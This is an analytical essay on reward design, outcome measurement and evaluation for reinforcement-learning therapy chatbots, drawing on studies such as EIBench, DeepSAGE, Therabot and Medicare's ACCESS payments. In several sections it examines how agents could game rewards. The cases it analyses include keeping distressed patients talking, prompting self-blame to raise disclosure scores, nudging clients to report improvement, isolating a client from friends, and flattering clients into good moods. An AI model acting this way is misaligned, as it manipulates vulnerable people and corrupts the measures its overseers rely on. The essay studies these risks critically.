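If the user's negative emotion goes from 60 to 50, then 55, then 40, while the relationship score stays fixed, the three progress scores are 0.05, −0.025 and 0.075. The adjustments are +0.25, −0.875 and +0.625, which sum to zero. If the conversation as a whole did fairly well, with *A* = 0.5, the replies receive 0.75, −0.375 and 1.125. Training then discourages the second reply despite the good overall result.

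On a scale where the good ending counts as 100, Qwen3-8B scored −22.4 before training. With only the outcome reward, it reached −4.9 and stopped improving after about 80 training steps, which is direct evidence that a model learns slowly from a single reward at the end, even in conversations of at most eight turns. Adding the progress scores without subtracting their average raised the score to 10.0, and the full method, which subtracts the average, raised it to 22.4. Zhu and colleagues argue that leaving the average in did worse because it acts as a second reward for the whole conversation and interferes with the outcome reward.

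Centring leaves the conversation's overall reward unchanged, but this is a weaker guarantee than the theorem's. The formula scores each reply on what happens immediately after it, not on what the reply makes possible later. The second reply in the example gets −0.375 even if it was the painful question that led to the relief. Enough such cases could teach an agent to avoid hard questions, even when conversations that include them end better. Zhu and colleagues do not test whether this happens.

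The progress scores in EIBench therefore mostly speed up learning, though they may bias the agent towards immediate comfort. The final outcome is also scored within the simulation, from the simulated user's emotion and relationship with the agent, so no outside result enters the reward. Some of what the agent learned carried over to a different company's simulator, where the 8-billion-parameter model scored −23.7 before training and 16.6 after. The gains shrank most in the comforting and getting-acquainted scenarios, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that the two simulators may score warmth differently. People compared the study's 15 untuned models in more than 4,000 judgements, but the published human rankings do not include the trained versions.

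### Two rewards written by hand

Some developers skip the simulated mood and write down a list of behaviours they want. Zhang, An and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSAGE*, do this for the first session of cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured treatment that works on the links between thoughts, feelings and behaviour. They divide the session into eleven stages, from greeting to feedback. A controller moves to the next stage when the client's reply meets the stage's goal or the stage reaches its turn limit. Within a stage, the trained policy picks one of seven intentions, such as "clarify" or "identify feelings", and a language model writes the reply. The reward at each turn is

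*R*ₜ = 0.5 × relevance + 0.5 × self-disclosure − 0.001 × turns spent in the stage

Relevance is the sum of a language model's probability that the counsellor's reply follows from what the client said and its probability that the reply fulfils the stage's goal. Self-disclosure is a score from 0 to 1 based on how many first-person pronouns the client uses and how often she mentions personal matters such as family, work and past experiences.

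Judging from the formula, an agent could raise the count by encouraging a depressed client to dwell on her failures, because the count doesn't distinguish "I finally called my sister" from "I ruin everything for my family". The penalty for long stages is also too small to matter. It reaches 0.01 at the tenth turn, the maximum for any stage, while self-disclosure by the simulated anxious clients averaged about 0.65 and so added about 0.32 to the reward per turn. As with the reward for mood, nearly every extra turn increases the total reward.

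The paper's tests partly support this. When the weight on self-disclosure was raised from 0.2 to 0.7, sessions lengthened from about 95 utterances to 114, and the average score for meeting stage goals fell from 0.70 to 0.66. At the chosen weight of 0.5, though, the trained policy finished sessions in fewer counsellor replies than a version that picked intentions at random (46 against 51 for anxious clients). The controller probably helps, because it moves the session forward regardless of how much reward the policy would earn by staying in a stage.

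Choosing intentions at random also provides a baseline for measuring what training on the reward added. With anxious clients, random choice scored 0.61 on self-disclosure and training raised this only to 0.65, so most of DeepSAGE's advantage over the other chatbots in disclosure came from the menu of intentions. Training improved stage completion more, from 0.77 to 0.85.

The paper's most worrying result comes from a safety test in which Zhang and colleagues gave DeepSAGE messages about suicide, assault and acute panic. The policy always chose to look for the client's unhelpful thoughts, even when a client said her partner had shoved her and she was afraid to go home. The researchers attribute this to the policy having no crisis action to choose, and they say the system should not be deployed as it stands. Adding a crisis referral would not be enough, because nothing in the reward would make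 the policy prefer it to a question that gets the client talking about herself.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning based Agent-Patient Interaction with Clinical Domain Knowledge*, wrote a reward for a robot that offers reminiscence therapy, in which people with dementia talk about their memories. They trained it on a simulated person, with these rewards in each round:

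| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| The person does not respond | −2 |
| An irrelevant response to a difficult prompt, a moderate prompt, or anything else | +1.75, +0.75, +0.30 |
| A relevant response to a difficult prompt, a moderate prompt, or anything else | +3, +2, +0.75 |
| Negative, neutral or positive emotion | −3, +1, +2 |
| Confused or not confused | −2.5, +2 |
| The session ends early | −200 |
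| The robot uses every memory prompt, or the session reaches 50 rounds | +15 |

A penalty for early endings makes sense, since a person who leaves gets no more therapy, but this one is too large. A round in which the person is silent, upset and confused loses 7.5 points. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Zhao and colleagues use, even an endless run of such rounds has a total discounted penalty of 7.5 ÷ 0.05 = 150, while an immediate early ending loses 200. By this arithmetic, the robot scores higher by continuing through any amount of distress than by letting the person go now.

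The robot has no action for ending a session, so it could not learn to stop when the person has had enough, but it could learn whatever keeps the person from leaving. The reward table also gives it an incentive to stay with pleasant, undemanding talk, because it gets 3.75 points a round, or 187.5 over 50 rounds, when a calm person gives relevant answers to easy prompts. It gets more points for an irrelevant answer to a difficult prompt than for a relevant answer to an easy one, provided the person's mood and confusion stay the same. These are possible ways to exploit the reward, and Zhao and colleagues do not report that the robot used them. They do treat sessions of 40 rounds or more as a sign of success. No person with dementia took part, and the two dementia nurse practitioners who advised them reviewed a diagram of how the robot's actions affect the patient's state.

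### Working backwards from the result

A developer can wait for the result and then work out which replies led to it, instead of writing intermediate rewards in advance. RUDDER (Arjona-Medina et al., 2019), an early method of this kind for deep learning, trains a network to predict the final reward from the episode so far, and rewards each action by the resulting change in the prediction. Suppose the network predicts that a client's PHQ-9 score will improve by 3 points, and raises this to 5 after she first mentions her drinking. The reply that drew out the disclosure gets +2 immediately rather than in the eighth week.

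These rewards have the form of potential differences, with a potential learned from data, but they replace the final reward, whereas shaping would add to it. If they sum to the original reward in every episode, the best policy is unchanged. In therapy, however, the network must still learn from the same scarce and noisy questionnaires. Its prediction can also rise for reasons unrelated to the agent. If the client reports that she has found a job, the agent's preceding reply would get the credit.

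Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, use hindsight to rewrite conversations. They start from 1,053 support dialogues between people, in which the person seeking help rated the strength of a negative emotion from 1 to 5 before and after. A language model reads a whole dialogue and proposes a better reply at some point in it, on the idea that a mistake is easier to see once the other person's reaction is known. A second model, trained on the original dialogues, continues the conversation from the new reply, and a third estimates the reward the new ending would have earned. They then train the agent by reinforcement learning on the original and new dialogues together.

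The agent thus learns from a second attempt at the same moment, but both the attempt and the rating at the end are simulated. Hong and colleagues found that ordinary language models simulated people who were too agreeable, so they trained the second model on real dialogues. They also trained another version on the least successful quarter of the dialogues, to represent people who are hard to help.

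Hong and colleagues tested the method on two tasks, counselling and persuading people to give up to $2 to a children's charity. They report that it produced more effective agents on both tasks than prompting or fine-tuning on the original dialogues. With simulated donors, half of them unfriendly or sceptical, the agent trained on rewritten dialogues raised an average of $0.85, against $0.64 for the next best agent. The charity task was also tested with fifteen real people, who kept whatever they did not give. There the agent raised an average of $0.57, against $0.51 for the best agent that relied on prompting alone and $0.52 for one trained on dialogues written entirely by a language model. With at most 45 conversations per agent and a standard deviation of $0.75, differences of five or six cents could easily be due to chance. The study with real people therefore gives little evidence that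 the method makes an agent more persuasive, and it did not test counselling.

These methods depend little on what the reward is for. Hong and colleagues used the same procedure, with different data and prompts, to relieve distress and to solicit money, and they acknowledge that others could use it to do harm. An agent that learns from one vague score per conversation may change little, even if the score is wrong. In EIBench, crediting individual replies added 27 points on the same objective. If that objective favours replies that please a simulated client over replies that help a real one, better credit assignment makes the agent learn the wrong behaviour more efficiently.

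## Measuring whether a client got better

Credit assignment takes the final score as given and divides it among the agent's replies. In therapy, that score usually comes from a questionnaire the client fills in, and it can improve for many reasons unrelated to the agent.

### What the scales measure

The PHQ-9 has one item for each of the nine symptoms that define major depression, among them low mood, poor sleep, tiredness and thoughts of being better off dead. The client marks how often each has bothered her over the past two weeks, from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day". Totals of 5, 10, 15 and 20 mark the start of mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression. Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams published the scale in *The PHQ-9* (2001) and compared it with interviews by mental-health professionals. Of the patients with major depression, 88% scored 10 or more, and 88%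 of those without it scored below 10. At those rates, if one person in ten is depressed, 88 depressed and 108 non-depressed people in every 1,000 will score 10 or more, so more than half of the positive results will be false alarms.

The GAD-7 uses the same format to score seven symptoms of anxiety from 0 to 21 in total, and 10 is again the usual threshold for moderate severity. Clinicians commonly regard a fall of 5 points on the PHQ-9, or about 4 on the GAD-7, as meaningful to the patient.

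A client's total PHQ-9 score can hide a dangerous change. If her sleep improves by three points while her thoughts of death go from "not at all" to "more than half the days", the total falls by one point, and an agent trained on it receives a small reward. Developers who train on the total need a separate rule for the ninth item, which covers thoughts of death.

Interviews add a trained interviewer's judgment to the client's own report. In the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM, the interviewer works through the diagnostic criteria, asks for examples and decides whether the person still has the disorder. On the 17-item Hamilton scale, a clinician rates the severity of depression from 0 to 52, and researchers usually count 7 or below as remission. The interviewer doesn't have to know which treatment the person had, while the client nearly always does. But interviews take up trained interviewers'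 time, so a developer can collect only a few, and the interviewer still depends on what the client chooses to say.

Symptoms are also only part of the target outcome. The World Health Organization's WHODAS 2.0 measures functioning. In its 12-item version, people rate their difficulty with activities such as household tasks, day-to-day work and dealing with strangers. Only later measurements can detect relapse. Ali, Rhodes and colleagues (2017), in *How Durable Is the Effect of Low Intensity CBT for Depression and Anxiety?*, followed 439 people in England who were in remission after a brief form of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). Within a year, 53% had relapsed, but a reward based on the last session would have counted all 439 as successes.

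### How much change is more than error

People who answer the same questionnaire twice rarely get the same total, even if nothing has changed. Kroenke and colleagues had patients complete the PHQ-9 in a clinic and again by telephone within two days, and the two scores correlated at 0.84. Jacobson and Truax, in *Clinical Significance* (1991), use such a reliability figure, *r*, to work out how large a change must be before error becomes an unlikely explanation:

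smallest reliable change = 1.96 × SD × √(2 × (1 − *r*))

SD is the standard deviation of the scores. The 2 accounts for error in both the first and the last score, and the 1.96 sets the threshold so that only 5% of people with no true change would exceed it in either direction. With a standard deviation of 6 and a reliability of 0.84, the typical error in a single score is 6 × √0.16 = 2.4 points. The typical error in the difference between two scores is 2.4 × √2, or about 3.4 points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a threshold of about 6.7 points.

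A fall of 5 points may matter a lot to a client if it is real, but two questionnaires from one client can't show that it is. The threshold for treating a change as real also depends on which group's scores are used to calculate the standard deviation. England's talking-therapy service uses 6 points for the PHQ-9 and 4 for the GAD-7.

Rewarding the agent only for reliable improvement filters out most false successes but also misses some real ones. By the same arithmetic, the score would fall by more than 6.7 points for about 2.5% of clients with no true change, 31% of those whose true improvement is 5 points, and 84% of those whose true improvement is 10 points. A developer training on many clients is better off using the raw change in score, because random errors average out over clients and a yes-or-no result discards information. The threshold is useful for telling a particular client,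 or her doctor, whether she has improved.

### Better scores without a better agent

Averaging does not correct for other reasons scores fall, such as recovery without treatment. Whiteford, Harris and colleagues (2013), in *Estimating Remission from Untreated Major Depression*, estimated that 23% of people with untreated depression recover within three months, 32% within six and 53% within a year.

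Like other events outside the dialogue, such recovery mostly just adds noise to training. But it misleads a developer who sees scores fall during a course and concludes that the agent caused the fall. It can also mislead a developer who compares this spring's agent with last winter's, if the two served different clients.

Regression to the mean has a similar effect. People tend to look for help when they feel worst, and screening admits those whose scores happen to be high that day. If the wider group's average and spread stay constant, the expected later score is

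later score = group average + correlation × (first score − group average)

Suppose the people who might respond to an app's advertisement average 11 on the PHQ-9, those the developer admits average 15.5, and scores ten weeks apart correlate at 0.5. Without treatment, the admitted group should then average 11 + 0.5 × 4.5 = 13.25 ten weeks later, a fall of more than 2 points. Part of this fall comes from measurement error and part from real recovery from a bad spell, so adding it to an estimate of natural recovery would count some of the improvement twice.

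Clients who stop answering can distort the average in either direction. *Objective User Engagement With Mental Health Apps* (Baumel, Muench and colleagues, 2019) found that the median app kept 3.3% of its users after 30 days. People in trials stay longer because researchers remind and often pay them. Still, *Dropout Rates in Clinical Trials of Smartphone Apps for Depressive Symptoms* (Torous, Lipschitz and colleagues, 2020) estimated that 26% of participants dropped out, or 48% after a correction for small trials that went unpublished.

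Suppose half of 100 clients improve by 6 points and the other half don't improve, so the true average is 3. If 40 of the improvers and 20 of the others complete the last questionnaire, the measured average is 4. If the agent then irritates ten more of the unimproved clients into leaving, the measured average rises to 4.8, though nobody is better off. Training could reinforce whatever drove them away. If clients who feel well stop filling in questionnaires, the measured average falls instead. A developer can count every missing questionnaire as a failure, which removes the gain from losing unhappy clients but penalizes the agent for people who recovered and left.

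A client may also be reluctant to report that the agent's help failed if she fills in the form inside the app and has come to think of the agent as someone who cares about her. An agent trained on the form's scores could learn to encourage this reluctance, for instance by remarking on how much she has improved just before the questionnaire appears.

### When therapy changes the judge

Even a candid client may use the scale differently after therapy. *Internal Invalidity in Pretest-Posttest Self-Report Evaluations* (Howard, Ralph and colleagues, 1979) describes a workshop meant to make participants less dogmatic. Afterwards they rated themselves as more dogmatic, apparently because the workshop had taught them to recognise their own dogmatism. In *Integrating Response Shift into Health-Related Quality of Life Research* (1999), Sprangers and Schwartz call such a change in how people rate themselves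 *response shift*. A person may adopt a new standard for what counts as severe, come to care about different things, or understand a word in the question differently.

One remedy is to ask the client after therapy to re-rate how she was before it. Suppose she rates her anxiety at 12 both before and after therapy, but afterwards re-rates her earlier anxiety at 18. Comparing the two ratings made after therapy gives an improvement of 6 instead of 0. But she may misremember, and people who have put effort into a treatment have a motive to remember the past as worse than it was. Questions that ask for a count, such as how many days she went to work, are less affected by changes in the standards she uses to judge herself.

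When the client's values have changed, no remeasurement will settle the matter, because someone has to decide whether the earlier or the later self should be the judge. Carroll, Foote and colleagues take up this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They add to the usual chain of decisions a variable θ, which stands for what the person values, and let the system's actions change it. The total reward for a conversation is then

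*r*(*s*₁, *a*₁; θ) + *r*(*s*₂, *a*₂; θ) + … + *r*(*s*_T, *a*_T; θ)

and the answer depends on which θ goes into it. Training on ratings as they come in uses the person's values at each moment. If a changed person would give higher ratings, the system then has an incentive to change her. Using only her final values leaves the same incentive in place. Using her initial values removes it but holds her to views that she may have good reason to abandon.

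Two invented cases show how hard the choice is. A client with anorexia wants to lose weight, but an agent helps her to eat and to think differently about her body. Her earlier self would rate the result at −5, and her later self rates it at +5. A second client wants to see more of her friends, but an agent persuades her that they are not worth the trouble and that its own company is enough. The two ratings are the same as in the first case. A rule based only on these ratings therefore cannot reward the first agent and penalize the second.

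Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. One of the overly cautious objectives accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of standards the person might come to hold. This would rule out both the agent that isolates the second client and the treatment for anorexia. Clinicians distinguish the two cases by other evidence, such as the medical danger of starvation and whether the therapist argued honestly. A developer can include some of this evidence in the reward, but must then defend a view of what is good for clients rather than leave that decision to clients' ratings.

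### What trials of generative chatbots measured

A randomised control group accounts for natural recovery and regression to the mean, because both affect the two groups alike. The Therabot trial, the first of a generative therapy chatbot, had such a group. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, NEJM AI, 2025) reports on 210 adults recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The participants had symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 access to Therabot and put 104 on a waiting list. They prompted users daily for four weeks, then left them free to continue, and measured everyone again at eight weeks.

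| Symptoms | Therabot, 4 weeks | Waiting list, 4 weeks | Therabot, 8 weeks | Waiting list, 8 weeks | Effect size *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | −6.1 | −2.6 | −7.9 | −4.2 | 0.85 to 0.90 |
| Anxiety | −2.3 | −0.1 | −3.2 | −1.1 | 0.79 to 0.84 |
| Eating disorder | −9.8 | −1.7 | −10.2 | −3.7 | 0.63 to 0.82 |

The figures are average changes on scales with different ranges. The effect size *d* expresses the difference between groups in standard deviations, and by convention 0.8 is large. Heinz and colleagues derived theirs from odds ratios in a statistical model. The difference in depression at eight weeks was 3.7 points. Dividing it by the standard deviation of the changes, about 6, gives a smaller effect size of 0.6.

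People with depression on the waiting list, who did not have the chatbot, improved by 4.2 points in eight weeks, more than half the improvement of those who had it. Dartmouth announced that users' depression symptoms fell by an average of 51%, but this before-and-after figure includes any improvement that would have happened without the chatbot.

The trial is good evidence that access to Therabot led people to report fewer symptoms than being on a waitlist did. It can't show how much of this came from the content of the replies, because users also received daily prompts and expected to be helped. People on the waitlist knew they were missing out, which may have discouraged them or led them to put off looking for help elsewhere. Staff also monitored the conversations and could step in, so the trial tested a supervised chatbot. The eight-week follow-up is too short to show much about relapse.

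*Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a study of Ash with no control group. Its first two authors work for Slingshot AI. The researchers reviewed 1,808 user records and analysed 305, from adults who scored at least 10 on the PHQ-9 or GAD-7 at the start, met the other criteria and completed at least one later assessment. The average PHQ-9 score fell from 15.5 to 10.8 after six weeks and 10.2 after ten, and the average GAD-7 score fell from 13.1 to 9.4. The ten-week change in depression had an effect size (*d*) of 0.93.

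That number is similar to Therabot's, but it comes from comparing people with their own earlier scores, so it includes the effects of everything that happened to them in ten weeks. About a quarter of the participants were also in psychotherapy, and more than a third took psychiatric medication. Hull and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement may reflect natural recovery or placebo effects, but argue that it is larger than published figures for either. They cite natural remission of 12.5%, improvement of 16% in the control groups of psychotherapy trials, and a placebo effect of 0.28 standard deviations for digital treatments. But a client can recover naturally and also benefit from expecting to, so the improvement has to exceed these effects combined. The figures also come from other groups of people, and two are percentages, which aren't directly comparable with a *d*.

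The Therabot waiting list is a closer comparison because both studies recruited through advertisements on Meta. People with depression on that list improved by 4.2 points in eight weeks without a chatbot, while Ash's users improved by 4.7 points in six weeks and 5.3 in ten. An improvement of about 5 points is therefore weak evidence that an app works. The comparison does not show that Ash is ineffective, because the groups had different entry rules and participants were not randomised between them.

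Selection may also have made Ash's result look better than it was. The analysis included only people who returned at least one later questionnaire, which excluded anyone who left in the first days. Of the participants who stopped holding sessions within six weeks, 22.3% had improved before they stopped. Hull and colleagues interpret this as people leaving once they feel well enough, but more than three-quarters had not improved by then.

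The study's counts of social contact are its most useful measurements for detecting response shift. After ten weeks, participants reported seeing people from outside their household 2.05 times a week, up from 1.43 (*d* = 0.38). The change was smaller for weekly phone conversations (*d* = 0.20) and for meetings of clubs or religious groups (*d* = 0.15). Perceived social support, which is a feeling rather than a count, rose more (*d* = 0.56). We would expect this pattern if clients had partly changed how they judge their lives. However, social habits may change more slowly than feelings, and the counts are also self-reported.

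A stricter test is to compare a chatbot with another plausible form of help. In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) compared Limbic Care, an app made by the company that employs most of them, with a digital workbook. They recruited 540 American adults with raised anxiety or depression scores who were not in therapy. For six weeks, 322 had the app and 218 had the workbook, which covered the same course of cognitive behavioural therapy in static text and images. The app group opened their material 2.4 times as often as the workbook group and spent 3.8 times as long on it, but depression and anxiety improved about as much in both groups.

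This is the most informative of the three results for choosing a reward, because a large increase in use brought no measurable overall improvement in symptoms. It does not prove that the app and the workbook are equally good and, since no group went without help, it does not prove that either works. The participants also knew which one they had. McFadyen and colleagues report that anxiety fell more among people who chose the app's structured "guided sessions", but more motivated people may both choose such sessions and recover faster.

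*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) better isolates the therapeutic content by randomising 185 adults to a chatbot built on solution-focused therapy, to ordinary ChatGPT, or to questionnaires alone. If the specialised chatbot beats ChatGPT, talking to a fluent machine can't fully explain the improvement. But with about 60 people in each group, a pilot like this can reliably detect only differences of around 3 points or more on the PHQ-9.

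Pooled trial results are compatible with a wide range of effects. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*, a meta-analysis of 11 trials with 2,220 participants, reports an average benefit of 0.46 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from a benefit of 1.02 to a harm of 0.10. The reported *p*-value of .01 is inconsistent with that interval, which includes zero. The predicted effect in a new setting ranges from a benefit of 1.50 to a harm of 0.58. In adolescents and young adults, *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* finds a significant effect on depression for chatbots that choose from prepared replies, but not for generative chatbots, whose results varied too much.

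The choice of control group does not clearly explain these differences. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* reports a larger benefit over self-help books (0.53) than over waiting lists (0.19), and no significant difference from conventional care. Since a book should help at least as much as waiting, the trials in the two comparisons probably differ in other ways, such as who took part and which chatbot they used.

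### When the score decides the payment

Some companies' earnings now depend partly on these questionnaires. In July 2026 the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs public health insurance for older and disabled people, began a ten-year test called ACCESS. It pays organisations to manage chronic conditions using technology, and part of the payment depends on results. One of its four tracks covers depression and anxiety. Slingshot AI is among the first organisations accepted, according to TechTarget's *CMS taps Verily, Noom, 150+ others to participate in ACCESS model*. Vaidya (2026) reports in *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027* that CMS plans to add substance use disorder and other conditions that year.

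CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* sets the fee for behavioural health at up to $180 per patient in the first year and $90 in a follow-on year. Medicare pays 80% of this, or $144 in the first year, and withholds half of its share until the results are known. An organisation receives full payment if at least 50% of its patients meet all their targets. If fewer do, the payment falls in proportion, to a minimum of half. For example, if 40% of patients meet all their targets, the organisation gets 80% of the full amount.

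The value of one more success therefore depends on how many the organisation already has. With 100 first-year patients and 45 successes, it gets 90% of $14,400. A 46th success adds two percentage points, or $288, which is twice Medicare's full payment for that patient. A 51st success adds nothing. An organisation just below the threshold therefore has a strong reason to concentrate on patients close to their targets.

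CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications* names the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 as the measures that count. Patients also complete the WHODAS, but for now the organisation treating them only has to submit it. At the end, patients answer one question about how much better or worse they are than when treatment began, and CMS will use the answers to adjust the targets so that they reflect changes patients notice.

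Payment does not depend on doing better than a comparison group. If Whiteford and colleagues' estimate of 53% natural remission within a year applied here, an organisation could come close to the threshold without helping anyone. It would probably fall short, though, because older patients with chronic depression may recover less often, and because patients who lose contact or miss the final questionnaire count as failures. CMS may also randomly assign a small share of applicants to a control group, according to its *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions*. That would help CMS judge the whole programme but would not change what each organisation earns.

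Letting organisations choose when to submit the final questionnaire also gives them an incentive to test repeatedly and use the best score. The original request for applications required a final result at the end of the twelve months, to ensure that improvements had lasted. The newer payment rules let organisations submit a behavioural-health result up to 180 days early, and a later relapse does not cancel the success. Suppose the target is a 5-point fall on the PHQ-9 and a patient's true condition never changes. With the measurement error worked out above, a single final questionnaire would show such a fall about 7% of the time. If the organisation gave the patient six questionnaires over those months and submitted the best, the chance would be about 24%. Having to meet every required target would make a false success less likely.

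No one has yet documented gaming in response to these incentives. The programme opened on 5 July 2026, so the first early results for depression can't arrive before January 2027. As precautions, CMS forbids changes to the wording, order or layout of the questionnaires, can audit submitted scores and recover payments, and continues to monitor patients' scores after an early success. It also measures improvement from each patient's own starting point, which gives organisations less reason to avoid severe cases but makes a high first score valuable. An audit can confirm a patient's answers without showing what she was encouraged to think beforehand.

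England has longer experience with recovery targets. Clients of NHS Talking Therapies, the public service for depression and anxiety, normally complete the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 at every session. A client who starts at 10 or more on the PHQ-9, or 8 or more on the GAD-7, counts as recovered if she finishes below both thresholds, and the national standard has been that at least half of these clients should recover. A client can therefore count as recovered after going from 10 to 9 on the PHQ-9, but not after going from 24 to 12. NHS England has since added a target for *reliable recovery*, which also requires a change larger than measurement error, so a one-point drop on the PHQ-9 is not enough.

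Collecting scores at every session allows the last available one to replace a missing final score. Clark, Layard and colleagues evaluated the service's two trial sites in *Improving Access to Psychological Therapy* (2009) and found that clients who had not completed a separate end-of-treatment assessment had improved less than those who had. Without the session scores, the sites would have looked more successful than they were. The official rate still leaves out anyone who had fewer than two treatment sessions, whereas the ACCESS calculation includes patients who drop out.

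Independent interviews can produce a very different recovery rate from questionnaires. Scott (2018), in *Improving Access to Psychological Therapies (IAPT) – The Need for Radical Reform*, applied a standard diagnostic interview to 90 people who had used the service and judged that only about 9% had recovered from their disorder. He made the judgements alone, and he had assessed all 90 people for personal-injury claims, so they do not represent the service's clients. The study can't replace the official recovery rate of about half, but it is a reason to interview a random sample of clients alongside the questionnaires.

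Auditors have caught other parts of the NHS altering figures to meet targets. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that about a third of English ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. There is weaker evidence that talking therapy services alter their figures. Some therapists have described pressure to improve recorded scores, but these therapists chose to speak up, so their accounts don't show how far the national recovery rate is inflated, if at all.

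## Short-term measures that stand in for long-term recovery

A developer who wants to train on recovery at six months has to wait six months for each result. The developer can instead use a *surrogate measure*, a short-term measurement used to predict a treatment's effect on a later outcome. In therapy, this could be mood after two weeks, hours of sleep or days of ordinary activity. Researchers running drug trials face the same wait, and since the 1980s medical statisticians have been working out when it is safe to use a surrogate.

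### When an early measurement can replace a late one

Prentice gave the standard answer in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989). Let *V* be the version of the agent that a client talks to, *M* her early measurement and *Y* her late outcome. Prentice requires that *M* predict *Y*, and also that

P(*Y* | *M*, *V*) = P(*Y* | *M*)

In words, once we know a client's early measurement, knowing which version she talked to tells us nothing more about her chances. If this holds, the late results follow from the early ones:

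P(*Y* | *V*) = sum over every value *m* of P(*Y* | *M* = *m*) × P(*M* = *m* | *V*)

The first factor is the same for all versions, so two versions that produce the same early measurements must also produce the same outcomes.

A correlation between *M* and *Y* is much weaker than this. Suppose that 50 of every 100 clients of the old version are in a good mood after two weeks. Of those 50, 60% recover within six months, against 20% of the rest, so 40 clients recover. A new version gets 70 clients into a good mood, partly by steering conversations away from whatever upsets people. At the old rates 48 would recover, but with this version only 40% of the clients in a good mood and 10% of the others do, which makes 28 + 3 = 31 recoveries. Mood predicts recovery among the clients of both versions, yet the version with the better moods has fewer recoveries. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

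*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) splits Prentice's condition into two requirements. All of the treatment's effect on the late outcome must pass through the early measurement, and the early measurement and late outcome must have no unmeasured common cause. The new version in the example breaks the first requirement, because avoiding painful subjects harms clients in a way that does not show up in their mood at two weeks.

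The second requirement is easier to overlook. Suppose that half of all clients have supportive friends, that these clients recover 60% of the time and the others 20%, and that mood itself does not affect recovery. With the old version, all the clients with friends are in a good mood and none of the others are. The new version also cheers up half of the clients without friends, so 75 in 100 are now in a good mood. The old version's recovery rates for each mood would predict 50 recoveries, but there are still only 40. The prediction is too high because the new version has made a good mood a less reliable sign of having friends.

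Nobody can check whether a new version meets Prentice's condition until its long-term outcomes are known. Evidence from earlier versions helps only if the new one works in the same way.

### The arrhythmia trial

The classic example of a surrogate measure failing comes from cardiology. After a heart attack, patients with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, and doctors prescribed them widely because they believed this would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared the drugs with placebo. It randomised only patients whose extra beats a drug had already suppressed, so the surrogate had improved in everyone who took part.

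Echt, Liebson and colleagues published the main results in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). The usual explanation is that the drugs could set off fatal rhythms, especially in a heart with a reduced blood supply. Extra beats predicted death in untreated patients, but the drugs added a cause of death that the count of extra beats did not capture.

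The trial revealed the harm because death is unmistakable and the investigators counted deaths in both groups. If a therapy agent improved clients' moods but made relapse more likely, the harm would be harder to detect, since many clients relapse anyway and few companies follow them for a year.

### Combining several early measurements

One way to make Prentice's condition more plausible is to measure more things. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang proposed in 2019 to combine several early measurements into a *surrogate index*, which is the late outcome one would predict from them:

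*h*(*m*, *x*) = average *Y* among past clients with early measurements *m* and background *x*

The background *x* is everything known before treatment, such as age and first questionnaire score. A developer estimates *h* from old records that contain both early and late results. She then runs a randomised comparison of two versions, collects only the early measurements, and computes *h* for each client. The difference in average *h* between the two versions estimates the difference in the late outcome.

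Suppose the old records give this formula for the fall in PHQ-9 score at six months:

*h* = 1 + 0.4 × (fall by week two) + 0.8 × (extra days a week spent with other people)

Clients of the old version improve by 2 points in two weeks and see people on one extra day, so *h* = 2.6. Clients of the new version improve by 4 points but see people on no extra days, and *h* is again 2.6. The new version would have scored higher on the questionnaire alone, but the two versions score the same on the index.

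Athey and co-authors tried the method on a job-training experiment in California. With a year and a half of employment records, they could have estimated the programme's effect on employment over nine years. Companies often use a much cruder method. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from industry, describes the "autosurrogate", where an analyst takes the short-run effect on a measure, perhaps multiplies it by a conversion factor, and treats the result as the long-run effect on the same measure.

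The index depends on three assumptions (*The Proximal Surrogate Index*, 2026). The first is that no hidden factor influences both which version a client gets and how she fares, which randomisation ensures. The second is surrogacy, Prentice's condition applied to the whole set of early measurements. The third is *comparability*, which means that early and late results must be related in the same way in the old records as in the new experiment (*Many Hands Make Light Work*, 2026).

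A new policy can break surrogacy or comparability. If the new version flatters clients into a good mood and the old one did not, recovery depends on the version even among clients with the same mood, so surrogacy fails. If a trial compares two versions that both flatter, surrogacy may hold between them, but comparability fails because the formula came from clients who were not flattered, and both versions look better than they are. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) notes that taking more measurements makes the index more likely to capture every route by which the agent affects recovery. More measurements do not by themselves remove hidden common causes such as the supportive friends.

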